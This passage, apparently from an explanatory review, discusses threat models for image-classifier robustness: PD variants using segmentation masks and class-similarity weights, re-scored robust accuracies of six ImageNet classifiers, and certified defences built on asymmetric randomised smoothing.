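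Muthukumar and colleagues propose a variant, PD-S, that computes the inner products using only pixels belonging to the object. The Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects, identifies these pixels by drawing a mask around whatever is at the centre of the picture. For one picture, the mask lowered the score of a change to the background alone from 1.4 to 0 and raised the score of a change to the object alone from 0.68 to 1.78.

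A mask can raise a score because it removes changes outside the object, which may point away from the other class and partly cancel the changes on the object. For the lionfish, the score for defocus blur rises from 0.40 to 1.28 and the score for motion blur from 0.43 to 1.29, so a limit of 1 would exclude both. Over the 5,000 pictures, the average for blur at severity 5 is 1.11. Masks help with harmless changes to the background, but they undo part of PD's advantage on blur. They also fail if the object isn't at the centre or the program outlines the wrong thing.

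Another variant, PD-W, accounts for how similar the classes are. It multiplies the half distance by a weight between 0 and 1 that is smaller for similar classes. At a weight of 0.25, movement towards a class counts four times as much as it would unweighted. The permitted set therefore shrinks most towards similar classes, so the threat model requires less stability in those directions. The reasoning is that confusing an English foxhound with an Irish wolfhound is a smaller failure than confusing it with a fire truck.

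The weights combine three measures of how far apart two classes are: the l_2 distance between their images, the DreamSim distance, and the distance between their names in WordNet, a dictionary arranged as a tree. Each weight is the square of the smallest of the three measures, after each has been rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Taken literally, this gives the most similar class a weight of zero, and the threat formula divides by the weight, so a working program needs a small minimum weight. PD-W also uses a perceptual network, so it loses one practical advantage that ordinary PD has over DreamSim.

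PD has an advantage for specialised tasks because it needs only labelled pictures and its unsafe directions change with the classes, while DreamSim's distances stay the same. If a classifier only separates animals from vehicles, moving a picture of a dog towards other animals no longer counts as unsafe. However, PD isn't meant to measure how visible a change is, so Muthukumar and colleagues don't recommend it as a substitute for a perceptual distance.

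### Re-scoring robust classifiers

If norm balls contain perturbations that change the true label, excluding those perturbations should give a fairer measure of robust accuracy. Muthukumar and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, all trained to withstand l_infinity perturbations. The tests first used an l_infinity limit of 16/255, four times the standard radius, and then added a PD limit.

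| Classifier | l_infinity only | l_infinity and PD |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 10% | 19% |
| ConvNeXt-B-ConvStem | 9% | 19% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

XCiT-L12 gains the most and overtakes ViT-S-ConvStem. Muthukumar and colleagues interpret the general rise in robust accuracy as a sign that the PD limit removes label-changing perturbations. But robust accuracy can't fall when the permitted set shrinks, provided the search for errors is equally thorough. It would also rise if the limit removed perturbations that fool a classifier without changing the correct label.

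The PD limit in this experiment was also 16/255, or about 0.063, instead of the 1 that the theorem suggests. A limit of 1 would have added almost no restriction to the l_infinity limit, because an l_infinity perturbation of 16/255 has an l_2 norm of at most 24.3 and so scores below 1 whenever the nearest stored picture is more than 48.6 away. A limit of 0.063 excludes the average blur and the average compression even at severity 1, though the l_infinity limit would exclude most of those pictures anyway. These accuracies therefore measure robustness to small attacks and provide very little evidence about the corruptions that motivated PD.

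Another problem with the attack is that AutoAttack searched the l_infinity ball, and the program projected the perturbations into the PD set only afterwards. If the program used the quick scaling method, a perturbation with a threat of 0.126 would shrink to half its size and might no longer fool the classifier. An attack that took the PD limit into account from the start could use its full budget in other directions. Shirian and colleagues found this advantage to be large for capped l_1 attacks.

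The accuracies under PD-S and PD-W are within one point of those under PD. Muthukumar and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that attacks mostly alter the object and that the classifiers fail to distinguish distant classes. But all three tests projected attacks designed for a different set, so the results may instead be similar because the attacks were weak. Muthukumar and colleagues acknowledge that adapted attacks often give lower accuracies and invite others to develop such attacks.

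### Weighted norms and uneven noise

A norm with fixed pixel weights is a simpler threat measure that depends on the perturbation's direction but not on the image. Unlike PD, it assigns the same threat to δ and −δ, so it would score (0, 3) and (0, −3) equally in the two-value example.

Randomised smoothing, a method for proving robustness, has developed in a similar direction. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the class that the classifier chooses most often. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation λ, if the winning class has a probability of at least p, no perturbation inside an ordinary l_2 ball of radius λΦ⁻¹(p) can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function.

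Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, allow a different amount of noise for each pixel value. If a_i is the multiplier for value i, the guarantee becomes

$$\sqrt{\sum_i\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{a_i}\Big)^2}\ \le\ \lambda\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The proven region is now an ellipsoid, which extends further where the noise is stronger. With λ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, equal noise gives a radius of 0.58. For a picture with only two values, noise multipliers of 0.5 and 2, and the same λ and p, the ellipsoid would reach 0.29 in one direction and 1.16 in the other. The largest ordinary ball inside it has a radius of only 0.29, so increasing the region's volume doesn't necessarily extend its reach in the worst direction. Hong and colleagues report both measures.

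The multipliers are chosen in one of three ways. The first is a fixed pattern that adds less noise at the centre of every picture than at the border. The second is a single pattern that a small network learns for the whole dataset. With either of these, the region depends on direction but is the same for every picture. The third and most flexible way uses a network to produce a separate pattern for each picture, so the region also varies with the picture, as PD's does.

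The proof for this last version assumes that the pattern computed from the clean picture stays fixed when an attacker alters the picture. A deployed system receives only the altered picture, so it might compute a different pattern. The guarantee then applies only if something keeps the original pattern in place. Hong and colleagues discuss this danger for earlier methods, in which the noise changed with the attack.

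Unlike PD, these ellipsoids describe where the noise can be strong while the classifier still gives a consistent answer. The method doesn't check whether the correct label changes inside the region. The ellipsoids stretch along individual pixel values, whereas a blur changes many neighbouring values together. The theory allows ellipsoids tilted in any direction, including the direction of a blur, but that would require a matrix with about 22.7 billion entries for an ImageNet picture, so Hong and colleagues use separate multipliers for the pixel values.
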